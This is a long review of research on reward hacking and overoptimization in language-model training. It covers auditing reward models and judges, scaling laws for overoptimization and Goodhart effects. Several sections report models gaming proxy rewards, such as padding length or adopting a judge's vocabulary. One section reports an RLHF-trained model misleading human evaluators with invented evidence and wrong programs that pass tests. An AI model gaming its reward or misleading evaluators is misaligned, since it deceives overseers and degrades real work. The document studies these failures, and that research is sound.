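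Shang and colleagues use the same analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on the target. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one. Many other errors are benign. For example, if the model's average reward is 0.5 and a bad answer gets 0.3 when it deserved 0, training will generally still make that answer less likely, because it scores below average.

Some reward errors even help. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the rest earn −1. If the model starts out more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one, training on these correct rewards first concentrates on the mediocre output and stalls there. When they wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 too, the model moved straight to the best one. They prove that the delay under correct rewards can be arbitrarily long if the best output is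 rare enough at the start. An applicant who could see both options would have chosen the one worth 1.

The same mechanism makes another error harmful, which is giving a bad output a middling score. If the model produces that output often, it can hold up training even though the best output scores higher. Shang and colleagues demonstrated this by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting rules, such as starting the response with a verb, and giving half a point for each rule the model followed. When one rule was much easier at the outset, the model sometimes learned only that rule. Rewarding only responses that followed both rules could teach it both. When the rules were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

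In these experiments, ease of learning plays the role that cost plays for applicants. KL divergence captures part of it, since making an output certain gives a divergence of log(1/p) if its initial probability is p, which is larger for rarer outputs. But KL doesn't measure how similar outputs are inside the network. In the analysis by Shang and colleagues, a mediocre output delays training more, and may block it permanently, if its features point away from those of the best output, while one with similar features may do no harm. Initial probability didn't fully predict ease of learning in the experiments either. With some pairs of rules, the model quickly learned both under partial credit, although one started out much easier.

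The proofs assume a single prompt, exact updates and a much simpler model than a neural network, so the theory may not predict real training well. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Reward models are usually graded on accuracy, or how often they rank a better answer above a worse one. The theory explains why accuracy alone is a poor guide to which reward model will produce the largest gain, and suggests not penalizing mistakes in which the worse answer still scores below the language model's average. This adjusted accuracy was typically a better guide, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers, which the theory also suggests, didn't consistently help.

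Russo reaches a compatible conclusion about selection. He compares fine-tuning on outputs that pass a proxy with fine-tuning on outputs that succeed by the true measure. The ratio of their immediate gains in true success is

(sharpness of proxy / sharpness of true measure) × correlation

where sharpness is how much the chance of success varies between the model's options, relative to the average chance. A proxy that is twice as sharp and has a correlation of 0.6 gives 1.2 times the gain of the true measure. Sharpness matters because selection on a blunt measure hardly changes anything. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the model picks each half the time, one round of ideal fine-tuning on successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

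Developers can improve a proxy by raising the threshold for success, but only up to a point. In Russo's simulation, a very high threshold favored options with erratic results, because they occasionally met it, over an option that was reliably good, and the true gain became negative.

### Dividing effort between several qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, stay closer to the original picture of an applicant. They adapt a model of employment by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift their effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. The paper's main result rests on four axioms: an output has several qualities, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are qualities, the AI system's effort responds to the evaluation, and effort is limited.

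The developers value quality i with weight w_i, and the evaluation rewards it with weight r_i if it measures it at all. The AI system divides its effort as if its own weights were

λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i for a measured quality

(1 − λ)·w_i for an unmeasured one

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behavior. The rest comes from the developers' real priorities, as far as the system has absorbed them. Wang and Huang assume only that the system behaves as if it maximized some objective, and they propose checking whether its choices under different budgets are consistent enough for an objective to explain them. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about preferences, but it doesn't address the problems of exploration and learning.

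Their Proposition 1 proves that, compared with the division of effort that would be best for the developers, the resulting division never gives more effort to any unmeasured quality and produces less total value. The *distortion index*, D_i, is the ratio of the system's weight on quality i to the developers' weight on it. For every unmeasured quality it equals 1 − λ, the lowest value any quality can have.

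Suppose a system has one unit of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only the first quality, at its true weight of 1. With λ = 0.5, the system's weights are 1 and 0.5. It spends 0.8 of its effort on the measured quality and 0.2 on the other, when 0.5 on each would be best. Total value falls from 1.41 to 1.34, a loss of about 5%.

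Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when its distortion index is above 1. That can't be right when effort is limited, because only the ratios between the weights matter. If we lower the reward weight in the example from 1 to 0.9, the measured quality's index drops to 0.95, but that quality still gets 78% of the effort. To predict where effort will go, one has to compare the indices with each other.

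A fifth axiom covers systems that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. Wang and Huang conclude that evaluation covers a shrinking share of the qualities and that reward hacking therefore gets worse without bound. Their assumptions imply that the share shrinks, but not that reward hacking worsens without bound.

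Suppose the example had 100 equally important qualities and the evaluation measured one of them. With λ still at 0.5, the loss is about 0.5%, because most of the effort goes to the unmeasured qualities, which all have the same weight. With λ at 0.99, the loss is about 80%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of the developers' priorities the system has learned. Wang and Huang leave testing the model's predictions to future work.

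Proposition 1 also doesn't show whether training made the system better or worse, because it compares the result with the best possible division of effort, not with the base model. Suppose the base model in the two-quality example had only half a unit of effort and divided it evenly, so that each quality was 0.5 and the total was 1.0. After training, the system has a full unit of effort and divides it 0.8 to 0.2, which gives the total of 1.34. The result is distorted, and the unmeasured quality fell from 0.5 to 0.45, but total value still rose by 0.34.

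## Finding out which features a reward model or judge rewards

In Wang and Huang's model, the weight an evaluation puts on each quality is already known. Developers can read the tests in a test suite, but a reward model is a neural network that outputs only a number, and a judge may not follow its written instructions. To find out what either one rewards, auditors edit answers and see how the scores change.

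### Changing one feature at a time

The auditor first lists features that might affect the score, such as length, formatting, tone, agreement with the user and correctness. The auditor then takes ordinary answers and writes a second version of each that differs in only one feature. The average difference in score between the versions is the feature's effect on the proxy. To find its effect on the target, the auditor has people compare the same versions or uses another gold measure. A model can game the score through any feature that raises the score more than the target. A reward model can also give too little weight to a feature that matters. If it scores right and wrong answers almost the same, for example, training will do little to make answers correct.

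Suppose an auditor adds 100 words of repetition to each of 500 answers, and the average reward rises by 0.2 points. The padded version should then win 55% of comparisons with the original, according to the formula for reward models. If people who see both versions choose the padded one only 40% of the time, the reward model rewards something people dislike. Now suppose training against this reward model raises the average reward by 1 point and adds 300 words of repetition to each answer. If every 100 words adds 0.2 points, padding accounts for 0.6 points of the gain.

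It would be easier to skip the editing and compare answers that already happen to be long or short. But long answers usually differ from short ones in other ways. Suppose a reward model gives one point per correct fact and ignores length. If long answers average five facts and short ones three, length appears to be worth two points, although adding empty words would earn nothing. The error can also go the other way. If the long answers in a sample contain more mistakes, a real preference for length may not show up at all. In symbols, the easy comparison measures

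E[R | long] − E[R | short]

while the auditor wants

E[R(long version) − R(short version)]

where both versions are of the same answer.

Comparing the rewards of long and short answers to the same prompts still predicts whether weak optimization will make answers longer, as the covariance formula showed. The edited pairs show how the reward would change if training increased length alone.

### Rewriting answers twice

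Editing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite them, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else. GPT-4o often made other changes too, such as correcting typos. If a reward model penalizes typos, those corrections raise the rewritten answer's score regardless of the attribute being studied.

Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, changing the attribute back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. For an answer y that was long to begin with, the estimated effect of length is

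R(lengthened version of the shortened y) − R(shortened y)

The typo corrections are in both versions, so their effect on the reward cancels.

To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the reward. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the easy comparison and the single rewrite became more misleading as the number of typos grew, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero.

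They then applied the method to several leading reward models. The easy comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artifact of how people measured it. We can see the difference in eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, for which they print every score. The scores run from about 0.08 to 0.17, and the three methods give these estimates of what being longer adds:

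| Method | Effect of being longer |
|---|---|
| Easy comparison of long and short originals | 0.014 |
| Original against one rewrite | 0.019 |
| RATE, first rewrite against second | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show how much the choice of method can matter. That choice can also change how well an attempted fix appears to have worked. The developers of one of the reward models had tried to remove several biases, including one toward length. By RATE's estimates, the model improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

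The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change, and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter asked to lengthen an answer may add facts, and one asked to shorten it may remove them. The second rewrite can't cancel this, so RATE may attribute to length some of the effect of content. The attribute also has to make sense for the text. When GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size."

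Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 reviews twice for about $60, so this part of an audit is cheap. RATE measures only how an attribute affects the reward, so comparing that effect with the target takes separate work.

### Measuring bias in judges

The same confounding affects claims that language-model judges favor their own answers. A strong model should often pick its own answer because that answer is better. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse, but a smaller problem remains. A judge that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and if it guesses, it will pick its own answer half the time even if it has no bias.

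Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison by testing how judges rate other models' inferior answers. For each question where a judge's own answer was inferior, they replaced it with another model's inferior answer and had the judge vote again. On 20 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers 34%, so its corrected self-preference was 20 points. Llama 3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and other models' slightly more, so it showed no self-preference. GPT-4 rated its own inferior news summaries about 20 points lower than other models' inferior summaries. Over 37,448 comparisons, about a tenth of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

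Judges may also favor models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from all four, though no judge graded its own outputs. They measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points in both cases. The bias averaged 6.7 points over the four families, and adjusting for human ratings of the answers didn't reduce it. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

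Familiarity may partly explain the bias, since judges could predict text from their own model family much more easily. Controlling for predictability removed 61% of the association between sharing a judge's family and winning its vote, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias.

A judge's stable bias toward its own model family shouldn't much distort a comparison between a base model and its trained version, because the judge would favor both. But if training makes the outputs more like those of the judge's family, the score could rise without any improvement. This could happen if developers used that family's answers as training examples.

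The order of the answers had a bigger effect. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge that picked at random would change its verdict only half the time, so these judges must have been responding to position. Averaging the two orders cancels the effect, but it turns every reversed verdict into a tie, which hides any real preference in those pairs.

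Other researchers have tried to hold quality constant in different ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's votes with those of three other language models, and reports that both the style of the answers and the judge's own training data influence self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses pairs of answers of equal quality. Grading the answers with models cost about $78, against an estimated $5,000 or more for people, but the model graders may share the bias under study. The judges in most of this work are at least a generation behind current ones, so the methods are probably more useful today than the exact percentages.

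The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and estimates what that rate would be if the answers were equally long. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give both figures for a model they trained with an ordinary reward model. It won 77.7% of comparisons before the adjustment and 52.4% after it. The 25-point difference suggests that length matters a lot to this judge. However, the adjustment relies on natural differences in length, so it may also remove credit for useful content.

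### Training a reward model on edited pairs

Edited answers can also help repair a reward model. Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, adds two kinds of pairs to the usual training comparisons.

The first kind, causal pairs, trains the reward model to respond to each quality that should matter for a given question, such as accuracy or conciseness. A language model lists these qualities, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

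The second kind teaches it to ignore everything else. Crome takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated one. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a Renaissance comedy become answers to a question about computer cables. Neither is any use, so the training label is a tie. If Δ is the difference between their rewards and σ(Δ) is the win probability it implies under the formula for reward models, the loss for a tie is

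−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest when the two rewards are equal. The developers don't have to name the superficial features that the reward model should ignore. They do rely on the lesson carrying over from useless answers to relevant ones, where the reward model will do its actual work.

Crome chose the better answer in 87.8% of pairs on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also mixes in answers to other questions. When edits changed the wording or presentation but not the meaning, Crome's average accuracy was 9 points higher than RRM's. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit but was 31 points worse on one that affected code. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome's overall lead over RRM was under 2 points, and it did worse than RRM on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

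On RewardBench pairs where the correct answer was shorter by at least 100 tokens (words or word fragments), accuracy rose from 63.5% with the ordinary reward model to 83.2% with Crome. This gain is about three times as large as the gain on the whole benchmark, so less reliance on length is plausibly part of the explanation. But these answers are naturally short or long, so they can also differ in other ways, which is the problem RATE was designed to avoid. Crome may simply be better at recognizing the kinds of correct answer that tend to be short. Testing it on pairs edited to differ only in length would settle whether it relies less on length.

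### Whether the gains survive optimization

A reward model that does well on fixed pairs of answers may still fail when a model optimizes against it. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with best-of-n, in which a reward model picks the best of n answers. When the reward models chose from 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 14% of the time, with ties in the rest. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. GPT-4 therefore preferred Crome's choice about twice as often in both cases, though GPT-4 may have biases of its own.

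The results on harmful requests are less reassuring. In the first version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) report how often the selected answer complied with such a request. From best-of-2 to best-of-32, the rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, so Crome slowed the increase but didn't stop it. Best-of-32 is also fairly mild optimization, with a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 from the base model.

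The 2026 version adds a test with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement-learning step. The model being trained wrote both answers in each pair, and the reward model chose the better one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, training with Crome gave a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, against 52.4% with the ordinary reward model. Without the adjustment, the rates were almost the same (78.5% and 77.7%), and Crome's answers were only 4% shorter. Another method, ODIN, which separates the reward for length from the reward for quality, nearly halved the length, but its win rates were much lower both with and without the adjustment. These experiments show that some of Crome's advantage survives moderate optimization, but they don't show what would happen in a long reinforcement-learning run.

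Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports a narrower correction. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, rewarded a model partly for how strongly its reasoning depended on the question and its answer depended on the reasoning. Longer outputs could inflate this measure, and the model's outputs grew until they reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The researchers then repeated the measurement on shuffled text, which has the same length but little meaning, and removed the part of the signal that shuffling left intact. With this correction, average length stayed well below the limit. This fixed the exploit they had found, but the corrected reward may have had others.

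### What an audit can miss

Auditors can test only the features they think of. Crome's tie pairs reduce this problem because nobody has to name the features, but the pairs contain only the differences that occur in the available answers. Srivastava and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for superficial features very different from those.

Someone also has to decide which features should count, and in Crome a language model does this. If it listed a confident tone as a quality, the training would strengthen a bias the developers wanted to remove. As a test, Srivastava and colleagues treated five superficial features, including emoji and length, as real qualities, and the resulting reward model was much less accurate. Whether a feature should count can also depend on the target, since a student may want a long explanation that an expert would consider padding.

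Testing features one at a time can miss combinations. For example, a confident tone might add nothing to the score of most answers but raise the score of those that cite sources. The average effect of tone would look small, but a model that learned to combine a confident tone with citations would score well even when the sources didn't support its claims.

The edits also stay close to ordinary answers. An auditor who adds 100 words to a normal answer learns little about how a reward model would score 10,000 words of repetition, and strong optimization can lead a model to produce outputs that no auditor would have thought to try.

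## Tracking the score and the target together as optimization increases

Developers can search for a reward model's weak points by optimizing against it and measuring the target along the way, rather than guessing what a model might exploit. They choose a gold measure, keep it out of training, and apply it alongside the proxy at several stages. These stages are saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, in reinforcement learning and increasing values of n in best-of-n.

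As optimization increases, the proxy and gold scores often rise together at first. If the gold score starts to lag behind, part of the proxy's gain is gaming. Once the gold score begins to fall, further optimization makes the outputs worse. A lag is visible only if both scores use a common scale, but a fall is visible on any scale.

Best-of-n makes this cheap, because one pool of answers serves for every n. A developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them on both measures and sorts them by proxy score. The answer in place k from the bottom is the winner among n randomly chosen ones with probability

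C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score for any n up to N.

If developers stop optimizing where the gold score peaks, they are also selecting on the gold score, so the peak will look slightly better than it is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore suggests keeping a final evaluation set that plays no part in such decisions.

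### The experiment with a gold reward model

The standard version of this test comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A smooth curve requires many gold scores, and human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and defined its scores as the target. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

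The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the base model's score is set to zero, these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how fast the gains erode (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the formulas by trying out several, not by deriving them, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

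"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calculates the KL divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25, or n of about 1,400. Choosing from 16 answers gives a score of 0.99, and choosing from 60,000 gives 1.16. Any n between about 430 and 5,200 comes within 1% of the peak, so in this example a developer doesn't need to find the exact peak.

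Relying on the formula is riskier for reinforcement learning, because a small error in β moves the predicted peak a long way. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1, this gives a KL of 20 if β = 0.4 and 41 if β = 0.35. It is therefore safer to keep measuring the gold score than to extrapolate from early checkpoints.

Larger proxies held up better under optimization, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

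The KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at any given KL, but the gold score at that KL stayed the same. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

They also connect the two coefficients to the kinds of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grows roughly linearly with d, with a slope greater than α. They attribute the difference to regressional Goodhart, which can slow the gold score's rise but can't reverse it if quality and noise follow bell curves. They therefore attribute the downturn, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart. This is plausible, but the fit doesn't prove it, since other failures could produce a curve of the same shape.

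If their reading is right, collecting new comparisons on the optimized model's outputs should help, because it adds those outputs to the proxy's training data. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, an assumption they didn't test.

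### How more comparisons raise the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the gold score of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of 2M draws averages at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, so no optimizer can gain more than that from the comparisons. A KL of K also limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies.

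Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter. Once K passes roughly log M, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons, moving further from the base model risks overoptimization with no prospect of a higher gold score. Real reward models learn something about answers outside their training comparisons, so I would treat this as a guide to how slowly the returns grow, not as a stopping point.

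Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M explained 99.0%, and the two fit almost equally well when the labels were noisy. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training the model.

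### The shapes the gold curve can take

A rise followed by a fall is only one way the gold score can change as optimization increases. Suppose we rank a base model's answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let r(u) be the average gold score at rank u. Best-of-n picks rank u with density n·u^(n−1). In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues state that for any bounded gold score, the expected gold score either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once.

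That is too general. If r(u) = 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, the expected gold score is 0.150 at n = 1, 0.160 at n = 2 and 0.151 at n = 10, and then it climbs back toward 0.160. A weaker claim does hold. The slope of the gold curve at n is

∫ r′(u) · uⁿ · log(1/u) du

and weights of this form can't change sign more often as n grows than r′ does as u grows. The gold curve therefore turns no more often than r does. When r turns at most once, these are the possibilities:

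| Average gold score as proxy rank rises | Expected gold score as n rises |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises throughout |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls (or falls from the start) |
| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises (or rises from the start) |
| Falls throughout | Falls throughout |

Khalaf and colleagues use the single turn to choose n. The developer scores one sample of answers on both measures, estimates r, and solves for the n at which the slope is zero. The developer then doesn't need the gold measure for each new prompt. The method is reasonable if the developer first checks that r turns only once.

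The shape depends on where the proxy's errors lie. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and best-of-n never lowers the gold score. Wahi works through two harmful errors in an example with five possible outputs. In one, the proxy overrates two poor outputs that the base model produces only 4% of the time. Choosing from 8 outputs raises the average gold score from 0.31 to 0.68, because selection mostly finds a good output. By n = 100, selection mostly picks the poor ones, and the gold score has fallen to 0.29, although the proxy score has risen from 0.78 to 0.95.

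The other proxy gives a high score to a worthless output that the base model produces half the time. The gold score then drops to 0.18 at n = 2 and continues toward zero. Checking a few dozen ordinary outputs would reveal this error but could easily miss the error on rare outputs. That makes it important to measure the gold score at the amount of optimization the developers plan to use. Even when a proxy's errors are unrelated to quality, the gold score can fall back if some of those errors are extreme enough.

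The gold score may also stay flat. Wahi describes an automatic process that repeatedly revised a system's prompt to satisfy a judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. A developer who watched only for a drop in the gold score would have missed this.

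### Predicting the curve before training

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the curves without training anything. Under ideal KL-penalized training, the change in any measure is the covariance given earlier, which involves only the base model's outputs. A developer can therefore score a sample of those outputs on the proxy and the gold measure, then calculate what both scores would be after training at each penalty weight. In the paper's experiments, estimates of the reward gain usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt.

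The prediction assumes an ideal optimizer. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL, but reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization fell well short of it. At high KL, where a downturn is most likely, the estimates also depend on a few high-scoring answers and converge slowly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on overoptimization, so their method doesn't justify skipping the gold measurements during training.

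Their theory explains why a weak penalty can be dangerous. If the reward model overrates an answer, ideal training multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor, and halving the penalty weight squares that factor. Averaging several reward models removes the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also say that Khalaf and colleagues proved the gold score inevitably declines. This overstates the theorem, which allows the gold score to rise steadily as well.

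### When people are the gold measure

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, the gold measure was right by definition. They acknowledge that this ignores any gap between the labels and what people want. In practice, developers often use human approval as the gold measure, and it can fail in the same way as the proxy because a reward model trained on people's choices may have picked up the weaknesses in their judgment. If the model being optimized learns to exploit a shared weakness, the two scores rise together and the graph looks like genuine improvement.

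Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. After reinforcement learning, human evaluators judged whether outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The evaluators could read the passage and run the programs, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose, but actual correctness hardly did:

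| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing.

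Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model never saw any of the passage, so the model could learn little from this training except how to sound right.

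Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that explained its reasoning before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They count only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, though a rising reward with almost flat accuracy would also be gaming. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts had affected about a third of the problem descriptions.

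Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They stand by their claim and defend their setup, saying that cutting long texts is common in popular training software and that withholding the passage imitated people who have no time to check it. I think the critics are right that the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But the critics' objections concern how the model became persuasive. They don't change the finding that evaluators who had the passage accepted far more wrong answers after training, which is what matters when choosing a gold measure.

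Human judgment can still be a good gold measure if people have time to check. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit. The extra time should go into checking whatever the proxy leaves out. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references, which people can tell from real ones only by looking them up. A second round of quick ratings would probably repeat the reward model's mistake. Opening the cited works for even a small sample of answers would expose it, much as hidden tests can for code.

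## Why a proxy that really causes quality can still fail under strong optimization

Adding explanation to an answer usually makes it better, and an audit that edits one feature at a time would correctly show that the effect is causal. But auditors make small changes to ordinary answers, while training can make large ones. Beyond the range the auditors tested, more explanation may do nothing or make answers worse, a failure called extremal Goodhart.

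Suppose an answer with L units of explanation has quality

4L − L²

and the base model's answers contain about one unit. An auditor who adds a tenth of a unit to such an answer sees its quality rise from 3 to 3.19. Quality peaks at 4 when L = 2, returns to 3 when L = 3 and falls to 0 when L = 4. If the proxy is simply the amount of explanation, it keeps rising throughout.

The base model's answers show almost no sign of this. If L varies among them along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, its correlation with quality is 0.98. Best-of-n would reach the peak at about 1,400 draws and undo the gain at about 40 billion. Reinforcement learning reaches that point more easily because it keeps sampling from the latest model. Moving the whole curve to L = 3 takes a KL divergence of only about 22.

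### Crowding out and limits on what is possible

A feature can also keep its good effect and still lead to worse results, because it uses up resources that other qualities need. Wang and Huang's model of divided effort showed a mild version of this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how bad the results can get when optimization continues indefinitely. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy covers only some of the attributes.

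Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, leaving out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity, which is hard to measure but no harder than engagement.

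Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 17.6. Moving resources toward the proxy at first raises utility, which reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each, the other two are at zero, and utility is 14.1. More engagement would still be good if nothing else changed, but by then increasing it reduces diversity and well-being too much.

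Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The recommender doesn't quite fit the general model, because squaring makes negative diversity use up resources too, so its loss stops growing once diversity reaches zero. There is also a limit to how bad an answer to a question can get. The theorem is more worrying for systems that act in the world, where an omitted attribute might fall much further.

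Limits on what is possible can make the target fall as the proxy rises, even when the proxy omits nothing. In an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proxy and target follow a joint bell curve, but only points within a certain distance of its center can exist. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the distance is 5. Points with a proxy value of 3.9 would have an average target value of 3.1, right at the boundary. At higher proxy values, the boundary forces the target down, to at most 2.2 when the proxy is 4.5 and to zero when the proxy is 5. Citations in a 500-word answer might work this way. Answers with more sources tend to be better, but the 500-word answer with the most sources is a bare list of references.

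### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy's highest scores may also simply be mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write

proxy = target + error

and ask whether a KL penalty protects the target. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does when the chance is 1/x³. A bell curve is light-tailed.

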